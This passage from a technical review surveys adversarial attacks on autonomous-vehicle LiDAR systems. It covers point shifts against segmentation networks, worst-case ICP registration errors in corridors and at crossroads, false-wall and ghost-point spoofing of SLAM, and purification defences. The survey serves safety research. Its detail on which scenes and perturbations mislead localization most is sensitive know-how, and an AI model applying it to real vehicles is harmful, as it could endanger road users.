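An older line of work does state its limits in metres. It began with *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network* (2021), which Tao, Duan and colleagues extended in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022). This work starts from the problem that hampered PGD against SECOND, where the gradient ignores points crossing from one voxel into another.

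Write o for a voxel's occupancy, 1 if it holds a point and 0 if not, and Φ for the result of the calculation centred there. The network's output at that voxel is o · Φ. An ordinary attack treats o as fixed. Tao and colleagues let it vary, so that the gradient with respect to a point p becomes

o · ∂Φ/∂p + ∂o/∂p · Φ

The second term measures the effect of emptying or filling the voxel. Because o jumps between 0 and 1, its true gradient is useless, so the attack replaces o with a smooth curve that drops steeply near the voxel's walls. Points close to a wall then get a strong push across it.

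The table shows Cylinder3D's mIoU on SemanticKITTI with and without the extra term. The limit applies to x, y and z separately, so a point can move up to 8.7 centimetres when the limit is 5 centimetres.

| Limit per coordinate | Ordinary gradient | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 0.5 cm | 34.4 | 33.6 |
| 1 cm | 29.8 | 29.1 |
| 2 cm | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| 5 cm | 9.2 | 8.5 |

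The extra term made little difference here but a large one on ScanNet, a dataset of indoor scenes. There, an attack with a 1-centimetre limit lowered another voxel network's score from 72.2 to 55.5 without the term and to 10.9 with it. Tao and colleagues point out that the indoor network's input features contained only colours, while Cylinder3D also reads the points' coordinates, so an ordinary attack can affect its output directly.

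These results can be roughly compared with the detection tests by the share of its clean score each model kept, though mIoU and average precision measure different things. Cylinder3D kept 13 percent at 5 centimetres. PointPillars kept 20 percent at 7 centimetres and 11 percent at 10, so the two look about equally fragile. SECOND held up far better against the same kind of attack.

Shifts of half a centimetre are smaller than ordinary measurement noise, which does not ruin segmentation. The result suggests that the network's decisions are sensitive to small shifts when an attacker coordinates them.

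Cylinder3D is probably especially vulnerable to attacks that shift points. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Mahima, Perera and colleagues, 2023) tested such attacks on six networks using 500 SemanticKITTI scans, and Cylinder3D was the most vulnerable of the six. PointNet and PointNet++, which read points without a grid, were the most resistant, partly because their code first rescales the coordinates, which also shrinks the shifts. SPVCNN, which combines voxels with a separate branch for individual points, did better than the pure voxel networks.

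Here again, an attack calculated on another network sometimes did more damage than one calculated on the target itself. MinkUnet kept 39.8 percent of its mIoU when Mahima and colleagues calculated the shifts from its own gradients, but only 26 percent when they calculated them on PointNet++.

### Which labels go wrong

In the tests by Mahima and colleagues, shifts did the most damage to common classes, especially road, pavement and terrain. On SemanticPOSS, however, LENet's score for the ground fell only from 81.2 to 74.8 with a limit of 6, while its score for cars fell from 78.7 to 41.7 and for rubbish bins from 42.2 to 1.6.

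Geometry may explain some of this. Road and pavement differ mainly by the height of a kerb. If an attack can move points in any direction, a shift of 10 centimetres can lift a road point to pavement height. In a range image, the point can only move along its beam. For a sensor 1.7 metres above the road and a point 20 metres away, moving the point 10 centimetres changes its height by less than 1 centimetre. The datasets and networks also differ, though, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

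Deleting points is a much weaker attack on segmentation. After Mahima and colleagues removed the most influential points, four of the six networks labelled the remaining ones about as well as before. Almost all of the loss came from the missing points themselves. Injecting points did more damage because it also changed the labels that networks gave to real points nearby.

### Attacks that invent the whole scene

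Bouras and colleagues removed the limit on changes. They used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic range image in 50 small steps, guided by a map of where road, cars and buildings should be. They left the first half of the steps unaltered so that a plausible street could form, then nudged each remaining step in the direction that raised CENet's loss. For comparison, they also generated a clean version of each scene from the same noise without the nudges.

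Across 1,024 scenes, a medium-strength perturbation lowered CENet's mIoU by 46.8 percent compared with the unperturbed versions of the same scenes. It also lowered the mIoU of RangeNet++ by 40.1 percent, although that model was not used to find the perturbations. A standard measure of realism, where lower is better, barely changed, at 108.6 for the perturbed scenes and 106.9 for the unperturbed ones. In one scene, a targeted attack made CENet relabel as pavement 35.8 percent of the pixels it had labelled as road.

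The percentage losses make the method look more effective than it is because the networks started from low scores. On the clean generated scenes, CENet scored only 9.2 mIoU and RangeNet++ 18.9, whereas CENet reached 61.7 on real scans in the LiDAR-SHIELD tests. The attack thus took about 4 points from a network that was already failing. A network given input so unlike its normal data may not behave as it would on a real street, although Bouras and colleagues argue that relative losses isolate the effect of the attack.

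The paper also stresses that its diffusion-generated scenes fool a second network better than SegPGD does. This is true at SegPGD's smallest limit, 0.004, where RangeNet++ lost 21.7 percent. At a limit of 0.016, CENet lost 91.6 percent and RangeNet++ 60.0 percent, with a realism score of 107.8, so SegPGD beat the medium nudge on all three measures. The diffusion method is probably most useful as a source of difficult test scenes, since it does not alter the scan of the street a car is driving down.

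### Cleaning the image first

One defence tries to undo the attack before the network sees the image. The 2025 purifier of Gkillas and colleagues looks for the cleaned image C that minimises

½‖A − C‖² + λR(C) + μ‖∇C‖²

where A is the image that arrives. The first term keeps C close to A. R is a penalty, learned from data, for images that do not look like LiDAR scans, and the last term discourages abrupt jumps between horizontal neighbours. λ and μ set the balance. Rather than solve this exactly, the purifier runs five rounds, each with a correction step and a small denoising network. It has about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million for LENet.

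On SemanticKITTI, the purifier raised LENet's mIoU under the strongest attack from 41.7 to 57.5, compared with 64.7 on clean data. Across the three attack strengths, it recovered 69 to 74 percent of the mIoU LENet had lost, and 57 to 59 percent on SemanticPOSS. On average, it beat both adversarial training (retraining LENet on attacked images) and another purifier a hundred times its size. For cars on SemanticPOSS, however, adversarial training reached 67.1, while the purifier raised the score from 41.7 to only 54.7.

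The purifier's gains were much smaller on a real vehicle. Gkillas and colleagues recorded a 20-minute city drive with a 16-beam sensor and segmented the scans with a LENet trained on 64-beam data. They had no true labels, so they compared each result with LENet's output on the unaltered scans, which makes the clean score 100 by definition. The attack lowered the score to between 32.5 and 43.7, depending on its strength, and the purifier raised it to between 40.1 and 54.1, recovering 11 to 19 percent of the loss.

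The bigger doubt is that the attack in these tests targeted only LENet, as if the attacker did not know about the purifier. The purifier is also a network, so an attacker who knows it can calculate gradients through both. Rotating the scan looked like a good defence for PointPillars until the attacker took the rotation into account. Until someone tests the purifier against an attacker who knows it, and against a gradient-free search such as Square Attack, the recovery figures are best treated as optimistic.

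### Do wrong labels reach the rest of the car?

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, list how driving systems use segmentation labels. Some use them to find obstacles, and others to trace the edge of the drivable area, which matters most where the car's detailed map is missing or out of date. Some localization systems also use the labels to discard cars and other movable objects before registration.

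Zhu and colleagues studied a physical attack in which a few ordinary objects near the road add small clusters of points to the scan. The clusters change the labels of points that the attacker did not alter, because the network classifies each point partly by its surroundings. In recorded SemanticKITTI scenes with five added clusters, Cylinder3D assigned the attacker's chosen label to 72 percent of the points on a target vehicle and labeled 63 percent of a target stretch of road as vegetation. The attack was less effective when the same clusters had to work across more consecutive scans. Against PointNet, its success rate at hiding vehicles fell from 83 percent over 5 scans to 55 percent over 30.

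In a real drive towards a parked car, the car vanished completely from PointNet's output in 44 of the 47 scans taken from more than 10 metres away, but in only 12 of the 23 taken from closer. PointNet is an old and simple network, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

They then measured the effect on object detection. Baidu's Apollo 3.0 driving software first separated obstacle points from background and then drew boxes around the obstacles, so a car labelled as background got no box. In ten KITTI scenes, the attack made Apollo's detector miss 77 percent of the target vehicles. Frustum-PointNet, another detector with a segmentation step, missed 87 percent. The search inferred the labels from the detectors' final boxes, so the experiment does not show how many wrong labels it takes for a detector to miss a car.

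There is even less evidence about the other uses. Mahima and colleagues suggest that attacks on ground points could mislead steering, but they did not test this. None of these studies fed the wrong labels to a path planner or a registration method. The likely effect on registration depends on the error. Labelling a building as a car would deprive the method of useful fixed points, while labelling a moving car as a building would leave misleading points in.

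## How far can shifted points move a registration result?

An attacker can change ICP's result even though it has no trained network, because ICP solves an equation whose answer depends on every point it uses. If an attacker can shift each point by up to 10 centimetres, the car's estimated position can move by about 14 centimetres between two perpendicular walls and by more than half a metre in a narrowing corridor.

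### ICP step by step

ICP starts from a rough guess of the car's pose, usually from odometry. The point-to-plane version, which is popular in robotics according to Tuna, Nubert and colleagues (2024), in *Informed, Constrained, Aligned*, then works like this:

1. Place the new scan at the guessed pose and pair each of its points p with the nearest map point q.
2. Reject pairs that lie too far apart, or give them less weight.
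3. Find the rotation R and translation t that minimise Σ ( nᵢ · (R pᵢ + t − qᵢ) )². Here nᵢ is the surface normal at qᵢ, an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the surface.
4. Move the scan by R and t. Go back to step 1, and stop when the corrections become negligible.

The sum in step 3 includes only each point's distance from the plane of the wall, so sliding a point along the wall does not change the sum. This suits LiDAR, because the beams rarely hit the same spot on a wall twice.

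Step 2 protects ICP against gross errors. A common filter, named after Cauchy, multiplies the influence of a pair by

1 / (1 + (r/k)²)

where r is the pair's remaining distance and k is a setting. Zhang, Laconte and colleagues (2024), in *Prepared for the Worst*, set k to 1 metre. A pair 5 metres apart then keeps 4 percent of its weight, but a pair 10 centimetres apart keeps 99 percent. The filter therefore does almost nothing against shifts of a few centimetres.

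ICP finds the best alignment near its starting guess, which may not be the best one overall. In *PESTO*, Yamamoto, Marchi and Tabuada (2026) started ICP from random poses, and it correctly aligned only 13 percent of KITTI scan pairs recorded within 2 metres of each other. Cars normally start from a much better guess. Yamamoto and colleagues also warn that most registration methods return correct and wildly incorrect results with the same confidence.

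### From shifted points to a shifted car

The effect of an attack is easiest to see for a single solution of step 3. Hold the pairs fixed and ignore rotation. The best translation t then satisfies

(Σ nᵢnᵢᵀ) t = Σ nᵢ ( nᵢ · (qᵢ − pᵢ) )

The outer product nᵢnᵢᵀ is a small matrix containing every pairwise product of the normal's components, including their squares. The sum of these matrices over all points measures how strongly the scene constrains each direction.

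Now suppose the attacker moves each point by δᵢ. Only the part of the shift along the normal, sᵢ = nᵢ · δᵢ, has any effect. Subtracting the old solution from the new one leaves the translation error:

Δt = −(Σ nᵢnᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ nᵢsᵢ

The minus sign means that if the whole scan moves forward, ICP moves it back.

Take two perpendicular walls with N points each, and a largest shift of 10 centimetres. One normal points along x and the other along y, so the sum of outer products is N times the identity matrix. The error along x is then just the average shift of the points on one wall, and the error along y is the average shift on the other. Each is at most 10 centimetres, so the total is at most

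√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 cm

The attacker reaches this limit by moving each wall 10 centimetres along its normal. For ICP, this is the same as the car moving 14 centimetres diagonally.

In a corridor the same shifts can do four times as much damage. Suppose the two walls converge slightly, so that their normals lean 10 degrees from sideways. With x along the corridor and N points in total, the normals are (sin 10°, cos 10°) on one side and (sin 10°, −cos 10°) on the other. The sum of outer products is

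N × diag(sin² 10°, cos² 10°) ≈ N × diag(0.03, 0.97)

The points constrain the car's sideways position about 32 times as strongly as its position along the corridor. If the attacker moves both walls 10 centimetres inward, the sideways effects cancel and the lengthwise effects add up:

10 cm / sin 10° ≈ 58 cm

Driving 58 centimetres towards the narrow end would bring each wall 10 centimetres closer, so the altered scan fits the map perfectly at the wrong position. A check that measures only fit would not detect the error. At a lean of 5 degrees, the error doubles to 115 centimetres. If the walls are exactly parallel and bare, the matrix has no inverse, and every position along the corridor fits equally well even without an attack.

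Ordinary noise does far less harm. If 10,000 points in the same corridor each have an independent error of 2 centimetres, the estimated position typically moves by about 1 millimetre. Zhang, Laconte and colleagues cite earlier driving tests with consistent results, in which LiDAR localization worked well in moderate rain and snow but sudden gusts of snow led to large errors.

Both worked cases obey one general limit. If d is the largest shift and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product, then

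‖Δt‖ ≤ d / √λ

An eigenvalue here measures how strongly an average point constrains one direction. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.5 for the two walls and 0.03 for the corridor, which again gives 14 and 58 centimetres. Some localization systems already calculate such eigenvalues to detect where the LiDAR is unreliable.

A small eigenvalue doesn't always mean a large error, though. In a corridor with parallel walls and an end wall that holds 5 percent of the points, the formula allows an error of 45 centimetres. The true maximum is still 14, because only the end wall determines the lengthwise position and it can't move more than 10 centimetres. However, an attacker needs to alter only that 5 percent of the points to cause the full 10-centimetre lengthwise error.

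Rotation is usually harder to corrupt. If the ends of a 40-metre wall shift 10 centimetres in opposite directions, and the points in between shift in proportion, the wall appears to turn by only 0.3 degrees. The same shifts would make the rear of a car appear to turn by about 7 degrees.

### A formula for the worst error

Laconte, Lisus and Barfoot (2023), in *Toward Certifying Maps for Safe Registration-based Localization Under Adverse Conditions*, extended this kind of calculation to rotation and to attacks on part of a scan. For each component j of the pose, such as sideways position or heading, their worst error is

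|eⱼ| = |νⱼ| + d Σₖ |hⱼₖ|

The sum runs over the corrupted points. Here hⱼₖ is the change in pose component j when point k moves one unit along its normal, and νⱼ is the error from ordinary noise in the other points. The attacker moves every corrupted point by the distance d, inward or outward according to the sign of hⱼₖ, so that all the effects add up.

In this formula, d is the cut-off distance of ICP's outlier filter. Laconte and colleagues assume that the filter removes any pair further apart than d, so the most harmful points are those just inside the cut-off.

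Including rotation changes the best attack. In one underground scene, the attack given by the formula moved different parts of a wall in different directions to prevent rotation and produce a purely sideways error. If the whole wall were pushed in one direction, ICP could partly fit the change by rotating the scan, which would reduce the position error.

The calculation simplifies the problem by covering only one round of ICP, treating the rotation as small, and assuming that every point already has its correct partner and that the starting pose is close to the true one. To test how much these simplifications matter, Laconte and colleagues simulated scans at 250 places on maps from Boreas, a Canadian driving dataset recorded over a year in all weathers. They corrupted a quarter of each scan according to the formula, then ran ordinary iterative ICP.

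In the vast majority of cases, the formula predicted a larger error than ICP made. Where it predicted too little, it was off by only centimetres and thousandths of a radian. With loose cut-offs, it occasionally predicted 80 centimetres too much, probably because some shifted points were matched to new points that happened to help ICP. Wrong matches do little harm on a flat wall, where any point on the same plane gives the same distance, but they matter for bushes and other irregular objects.

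This makes the formula a good approximation, but not a guaranteed limit. The test used only the shifts that the formula predicts to be worst, so it can't rule out that other shifts do more damage to the real, iterative algorithm.

### Some streets are much weaker than others

Laconte and colleagues used their formula to calculate how much of a scan an attacker would have to corrupt. They set the cut-off at 30 centimetres, divided the view into 30 sectors, and called a pose unsafe if it had more than a 1 percent chance of being over 20 centimetres off along or across the road.

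On the Boreas route, the car could tolerate corruption of about 15 percent of the scan on average. It could tolerate about 20 percent on small streets lined with houses, 12 percent on a wide main road, and only 6.5 percent, or about two sectors, at a large crossroads with almost no structures nearby. In the worked case with two perpendicular walls, shifting 6.5 percent of the points by 30 centimetres would move the result by only about 4 centimetres.

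The tolerable corruption also depends on which errors matter. Allowing 50 centimetres of error along the road increased it in the city and in underground tunnels, where position along the direction of travel is most vulnerable, but not noticeably in a forest. When a limit of about 3 degrees on heading error was added instead, some stretches of the main road and the tunnels could tolerate almost no corruption.

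At one place in the forest recordings, a robot leaving a garage was surrounded by snowbanks and had only one wall to rely on. The tolerable share of shifted points fell to 10 percent there. During the recording, a truck parked next to that wall slightly offset the measurements. Harmful shifts can therefore arise without an attacker, although a parked truck is unlikely to produce the worst possible pattern.

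### A network that learns to mislead ICP

Zhang, Laconte and colleagues dropped the assumptions of fixed pairs and a single round. They trained a neural network to take in a scan and output a shifted version that misleads the complete ICP algorithm. Its training loss was, in simplified form,

−(position error) + 10 × average of max(0, ‖δᵢ‖ − λ)²

In this formula, λ is the perturbation budget. The first term rewards the network for a large error, and the second penalises any point that moves further than λ. Training the network required a differentiable version of ICP. The network was first trained to reproduce scans unchanged, because an untrained network's output was too unlike the map for ICP to give useful gradients.

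They trained it on 20,000 scans from two Boreas drives and tested it on four others, which covered about 32 kilometres in total and included rain, falling snow and piled-up snow. Each scan had 10,000 points. ICP started with an error of up to 30 centimetres along each axis and up to 10 degrees in rotation. It used the Cauchy filter and ignored pairs of points more than 5 metres apart.

Two simple attacks served as comparisons. One moved the whole scan in a random horizontal direction, and the other moved each point along its own normal. The table shows the mean horizontal position error, which was 0.07 metres without an attack.

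| Budget per point | Whole scan moved | Points moved along normals | Learned attack | Learned error per metre of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.16 m | 1.31 m | 1.86 m | 1.86 m |
| 2 m | 2.17 m | 2.50 m | 3.21 m | 1.61 m |
| 3 m | 3.14 m | 3.57 m | 4.47 m | 1.49 m |
| 4 m | 4.12 m | 4.49 m | 5.49 m | 1.37 m |
| 5 m | 5.07 m | 5.21 m | 6.48 m | 1.30 m |

Even at the smallest budget, the learned attack raised the mean error to more than 25 times its value on clean scans. A uniform shift would cause most of that increase, because if every point moves about a metre in the same direction, any accurate registration method will produce a pose about a metre off. The network raises the error from 1.16 to 1.86 metres.

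The budget in this test was a soft limit, and some points overshot it. To compensate, the simple attacks got an extra 16 to 18 centimetres, which is why moving the whole scan produced errors of more than 1 metre in the first row. The overshoot may also partly explain the high 1.86 metres per metre of budget, since an overshoot matters more when the budget is small.

The error depended on the location, as it does in the formula. With a budget of 1 metre, the mean error stayed below 2.2 metres at most locations but reached 3 to 5 metres at the most vulnerable ones. These included two residential intersections with small houses and a parking lot, and stretches of road with large parking lots on both sides. A stretch with trees on both sides resisted the attack well. The worked cases span a similar range, with errors of 1.4 times the largest shift for two perpendicular walls and 5.8 times for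 the corridor.

Zhang, Laconte and colleagues also compared their network with the 2023 formula, which they extended to the whole scan with the same 1-metre limit. The two methods produced similar errors in many places. The formula produced larger errors in orderly surroundings, such as a highway beside buildings, while the network produced larger errors in irregular ones, sometimes by a wide margin. Neither method therefore reliably finds the worst case, and the larger of the two errors is the better estimate of it for any given place.

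These results give little direct evidence about shifts of a few centimetres, because the smallest budget was 1 metre, ten times the largest in the detection tests. If errors shrank in proportion to the budget, a 10-centimetre attack would cause a mean error of just under 20 centimetres, and 30 to 50 centimetres at the weakest places. The equations make this scaling plausible, because small shifts are less likely to change the pairs, but the estimates are untested extrapolations.

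The test also matched each scan on its own, without odometry. In a moving car, one wrong pose can become the starting guess for the next scan and increase the error, or it can conflict with the measured motion and reveal the attack. Zhang, Laconte and colleagues also dropped the runs in which ICP did not converge within 100 iterations, and they don't report how many there were. Those runs might have produced even larger errors, but a car might also have recognised them easily as failures. The shifts did not have to resemble those of a real event, and the network could move points sideways as well as along the beam.

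### Steering the car to a chosen position

An attacker may care more about which wrong pose the car estimates than about the size of the error. Yoshida, Hojo and Fujino (2022), in *Adversarial Scan Attack against Scan Matching Algorithm for Pose Estimation*, showed how to target a chosen pose. The attacker places the new scan at the false pose and measures the average squared distance between its points and the matching points in the previous scan. The attacker then uses gradient steps to alter the scan and make this distance as small as possible. If the attack succeeds, the false pose fits better than the true one and ICP converges to it.

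Yoshida and colleagues tested this in a simulated corridor, with a robot whose LiDAR measured 120 distances in a flat half-circle. The attacker could change only the distances, so points moved only along their beams. They do not state a limit on the size of the shifts, and they assumed that the attacker could predict the robot's next pose and scan.

The robot drove 4.61 metres while the attacker tried to make it register half that distance. By controlling the beams up to 50 degrees on either side of straight ahead, the attacker reduced ICP's estimate to 2.33 metres. The map the robot built from these poses was badly distorted and included a side wall that didn't exist.

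The same altered scans also caused an error in NDT, the normal distributions transform, which estimated 2.34 metres. NDT divides the reference scan into cells, describes the points in each cell by their average position and spread, and searches for the pose at which the new points best fit these descriptions. Yoshida and colleagues had calculated the shifts using only ICP's error measure, so the attack worked on NDT without using any details of that method. *Characterizing Lidar Point-Cloud Adversities Using a Vector Field Visualization* (2025) argues more generally that any mechanism that corrupts scans will affect all registration methods, though to different degrees.

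The beams that hit the wall facing the robot mattered most. This agrees with the equation for the corridor with an end wall, where a few points determine the position along the direction of travel. In a test on one pair of scans, the robot had moved 39 centimetres and the attacker wanted ICP to estimate 19 centimetres. When the attacker controlled the beams on only one side, from straight ahead to 50 degrees, ICP's best fit fell only to 24 centimetres.

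When Yoshida and colleagues gave ICP the robot's true motion as its starting guess, it still moved towards the false pose, because the attack had changed which pose fit best. The correct guess helped NDT more. NDT kept its original estimate when the attacker controlled less than 40 degrees on each side, or only one side, but not when the attacker controlled more. These results come from one small, flat and very regular scene, so they show that an attacker can steer the estimate, but not how often this would work on a street.

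### Can a system guarantee a maximum error?

The learned attack causes a large error, but another attack may cause a larger one. For safety, an engineer would rather have a limit on the error that no attack within the budget can exceed. Two recent methods calculate such limits, but both depend on assumptions that an attacker could break.

PESTO, the method of Yamamoto and colleagues, looks for similar tetrahedra (shapes with four corners) in the two scans and calculates the pose from one matched pair, so its result depends on only four pairs of points. If the error of each pair of points stays below a known limit, a theorem gives the largest possible error in rotation and translation. The theorem also covers deliberate shifts, because it doesn't assume that the errors are random. However, the four pairs must be at least roughly correct, and an attacker could try to make a false match look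 better than the true one. Yamamoto and colleagues checked the theorem's maximum errors on 100 KITTI scans and describe them as relatively conservative, that is, well above the errors that occur in practice.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, instead add up the largest effect each point's measurement error could have on the point-to-plane ICP result. Their system combines this with an inertial sensor and reports a region that should contain the true position, and always did in their experiments with several kinds of robot. In directions that the scene constrains only weakly, the system ignores the LiDAR and keeps the inertial prediction. This would limit the corridor attack if the system detected that the corridor was weakly constrained.

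The guarantee holds only while the errors stay within limits based on the sensor's specifications and calibration. A coordinated shift of 10 centimetres would be several times the stated accuracy of many LiDAR sensors, so the system would report a region that is too small. An engineer could raise the assumed limit to 10 centimetres, but in the narrowing corridor a LiDAR-only region would then have to extend at least 58 centimetres in each direction to remain valid. The higher limit would still cover only shifted points, not false echoes, as in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), or deleted landmarks, as in *DisorientLiDAR* (2025).

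## When does localization fail on a vehicle?

In trials with small vehicles, false or missing LiDAR points shifted the estimated position by about 3 to 8 metres. Localization failed when the altered points outweighed the real ones in a direction that the scene constrained only weakly. It also failed in simulation when false points moved so slowly that the software followed them.

Only a simulated attack can shift every point in a scan at will. Interference from the roadside reaches only one sector of the scan, but it can erase a whole wall there or make a false one appear.

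Much smaller errors are dangerous. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which a car touches its lane line after drifting 29 centimetres on a local road or 74 centimetres on a highway.

Most of the systems in these studies use SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which builds a map from the car's own scans while locating the car on it. A wrong pose can therefore corrupt the map, which can in turn cause errors in later poses.

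### When the landmarks lie in one direction

Nagata and colleagues studied two changes to the scan, each covering an 80-degree sector. Removal deleted the points in the sector or replaced them with random noise. Injection put a false wall there at a fixed distance. They tested three localization methods: KISS-ICP, which aligns each scan with recent ones; A-LOAM, which matches edges and flat surfaces; and hdl_localization, which uses NDT on a stored map. None of the three received inertial or satellite data.

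To predict where such a change would do harm, they designed a vulnerability score. It builds on the matrix from the ICP equations, extended to rotation, which measures how strongly a scan constrains each kind of movement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the movement u that the whole scan constrains least.
2. For each point i, find the movement vᵢ that this point constrains most. The point's importance is |u · vᵢ|, a number between 0 and 1.
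3. Divide the view into 72 sectors of 5 degrees and add up the importance of the points in each. Call the sum for sector k Sₖ.
4. Take the sector with the largest sum as the centre, let dₖ be the number of sectors between it and sector k, and compute

score = Σ Sₖ (8 − dₖ)

Important points within 40 degrees of the centre raise the score, and those further away lower it. When the score is high, a single 80-degree gap could remove most of the points that constrain the pose in its weakest direction. A square with buildings on all sides would score low, while the corridor with an end wall would score high because nearly all the points that fix the car's lengthwise position lie straight ahead.

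Nagata and colleagues simulated the interference at 16 positions and ran each case ten times. The table shows the mean position error in metres for the two highest bands of the score.

| Method | Score | Points deleted | Points replaced by noise | False wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | −3,000 to −1,000 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 7.73 |
| KISS-ICP | above −1,000 | 1.32 | 8.80 | 16.74 |
| A-LOAM | −3,000 to −1,000 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
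| A-LOAM | above −1,000 | 3.14 | 2.61 | 4.09 |
| hdl_localization | −3,000 to −1,000 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| hdl_localization | above −1,000 | 1.85 | 3.76 | 2.95 |

Nagata and colleagues conclude that errors stay low below a score of −1,000 and rise sharply above it. Eight of the nine comparisons in the table fit this pattern. The exception is KISS-ICP with a false wall, where the error was already almost 8 metres at scores below −1,000. They suggest that operators consider adding other sensors wherever a route exceeds this score.

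A high score also doesn't guarantee failure. For A-LOAM and hdl_localization, results at scores above −1,000 varied so much that the standard deviation was about as large as the mean or larger. In another simulation, interference at the ten highest-scoring places along a route caused an average error of only 0.4 metres, less than interference at random places caused. The error rose to between 11 and 14 metres only when the altered sector covered landmarks that mattered in many successive scans.

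The real test used a small ground vehicle with a 32-beam LiDAR on an outdoor course. Removal caused errors of 8.4 metres for KISS-ICP, 6.1 for A-LOAM and 4.2 for hdl_localization. Injection caused errors of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres, in the same order. Injection had usually done more harm than removal in simulation, but in the real test the false wall filled only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 rows.

Two choices in the set-up affect these figures. Nagata and colleagues limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres so that the score would vary along the course. This removed distant landmarks and probably made the attack easier. They also measured error as the distance to the nearest point on the normal path. A position 5 metres too far along that path would count as no error, so the true errors may have been larger.

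The localization error may appear only after the interference has stopped. *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM* (Fukunaga and Sugawara, 2024) simulated random false points behind a car for 5 metres of driving. The points mainly distorted the height of the map, because the sky has no landmarks and the software removes most road points before matching. Longer attacks made a downhill road appear uphill on the map.

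The estimated position drifted sideways only after the false points ended, and was 5 metres off about 125 metres later. The planner then chose a path angled 3 degrees towards the opposite lane. *SLAMSpoof* describes this earlier attack as having no major horizontal effect, which is true of the map but not of the estimated position. However, the 5-metre drift comes from a single simulated street.

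### False points among many real landmarks

The false wall in *SLAMSpoof* rarely worked in places with landmarks on all sides. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, the same group changed the wall's shape and made it move, and it then worked in such places too.

The original wall curved around the sensor, so its surface normals pointed in many directions and the false constraints partly cancelled. A flat wall or a right-angled corner concentrates these constraints in one or two directions. These shapes stayed effective when they covered about half as much of the view as the curved wall needed.

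The new wall also moved nearer or farther from one scan to the next. If it moved too far, the outlier filter would discard its points. The largest errors occurred when the wall moved 98 centimetres between scans with the filter's cut-off at 1 metre, and 49 centimetres with the cut-off at 50 centimetres. This agrees with Laconte and colleagues' formula for the worst ICP error, in which the most harmful points lie just inside the cut-off.

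The group simulated both kinds of wall at 100 positions along each of three drives from a university campus. They counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 metres. On average over three SLAM methods, attacks with the fixed, curved wall succeeded in 22.8 percent of cases and attacks with the new wall in 87.2 percent.

Two of the three methods, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine LiDAR with an inertial measurement unit, a sensor that measures acceleration and rate of turn. *SLAMSpoof* had recommended this as a possible defence, but here it gave little protection.

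In a real indoor test with a 16-beam LiDAR, the new attack succeeded almost every time against all three methods. The group processed each recording 100 times with different random starting values, so the success rate shows that the result doesn't depend on those values, but it gives little information about how often the attack would work in other buildings.

Creating the false wall requires interference that matches the LiDAR's timing and scan pattern. Newer sensors randomize their timing or mark their pulses to reject pulses from other sources, and the group expects both measures to make the attack less effective.

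These protections don't help against reflections of the sensor's own pulses. *MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) studies ghost points, which appear when a pulse bounces off a reflective surface before reaching a real object. The sensor calculates positions as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it records the object in the wrong place. If the reflective surface turns, the ghost points move through the scan even though the real objects stand still.

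In one test, an electric wheelchair carried a LiDAR that marks its pulses along an outdoor course. The position error was 6.0 metres for KISS-ICP, 4.8 for GLIM and 3.5 for FAST-LIO2. GLIM and FAST-LIO2 use an inertial sensor, but they also differ from KISS-ICP in other ways, so the sensor may not explain their smaller errors. A car on a highway reaches its lane line after drifting 74 centimetres, and both of their errors were more than four times that distance.

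The reflecting surface both creates ghost points and hides real ones, and the group simulated the two effects separately. Hiding real points alone left the error at 0.13 to 0.24 metres, while ghost points alone caused errors of 2.2 to 3.3 metres. Both results agree with the simulations in *SLAMSpoof*, where deleting points did little damage if enough landmarks remained elsewhere. The effect of the ghost points depended strongly on distance. When the surface was more than 3 metres from the vehicle's path, the carefully chosen position lost most of its advantage over a random one.

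### Hiding what a registration network matches

Missing points do more damage when registration depends on a few parts of the scan, as it does in many trained registration networks. These networks find distinctive points or patches in two scans, match them, and calculate the pose from the matches they score highest.

*DisorientLiDAR* covers three such networks. HRegNet first matches 256 selected points, then refines the result in two more stages. D3Feat scores points by how distinctive they are and keeps the top 250. GeoTransformer matches larger patches, calculates a candidate pose from each, and chooses the pose that agrees with the most matches.

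The attack deleted the points around the most trusted matches. The researchers varied the number of hidden regions from 1 to 10 and their width from 0.3 to 3 metres, using three KITTI drives. They counted a pair of scans as correctly registered if it had a position error below 0.3 metres and a rotation error below 0.5 degrees. The table shows the range of results from the mildest to the most severe condition.

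| Network | Pairs registered correctly | Mean position error | Mean rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRegNet | 66.3% to 52.6% | 0.32 to 0.40 m, no clear trend | 2.5° to 3.3°, no clear trend |
| D3Feat | 72.9% to 56.9% | 0.10 to 0.54 m | 0.4° to 2.4° |
| GeoTransformer | 94.4% to 78.9% | 0.07 to 0.68 m | 0.2° to 4.8° |

Hiding random regions, or the least trusted ones, did less harm. This supports the idea that the networks depend on a few places.

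The researchers call GeoTransformer the most robust of the three networks, which is true when the hidden regions are few and small. In the most severe condition, it lost nearly as many correct pairs as D3Feat and had the largest average errors. Almost four fifths of its pairs were still within 0.3 metres, so the rest must have been off by more than 2 metres on average. Such a network can look reliable for most of a drive and then make large errors.

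Without a map, a single failure affects the rest of the route, because each pose is calculated from the previous one. After an error in heading, the estimated route continues in the wrong direction even if all later registration is perfect. Some of the estimated KITTI routes were turned by about 180 degrees.

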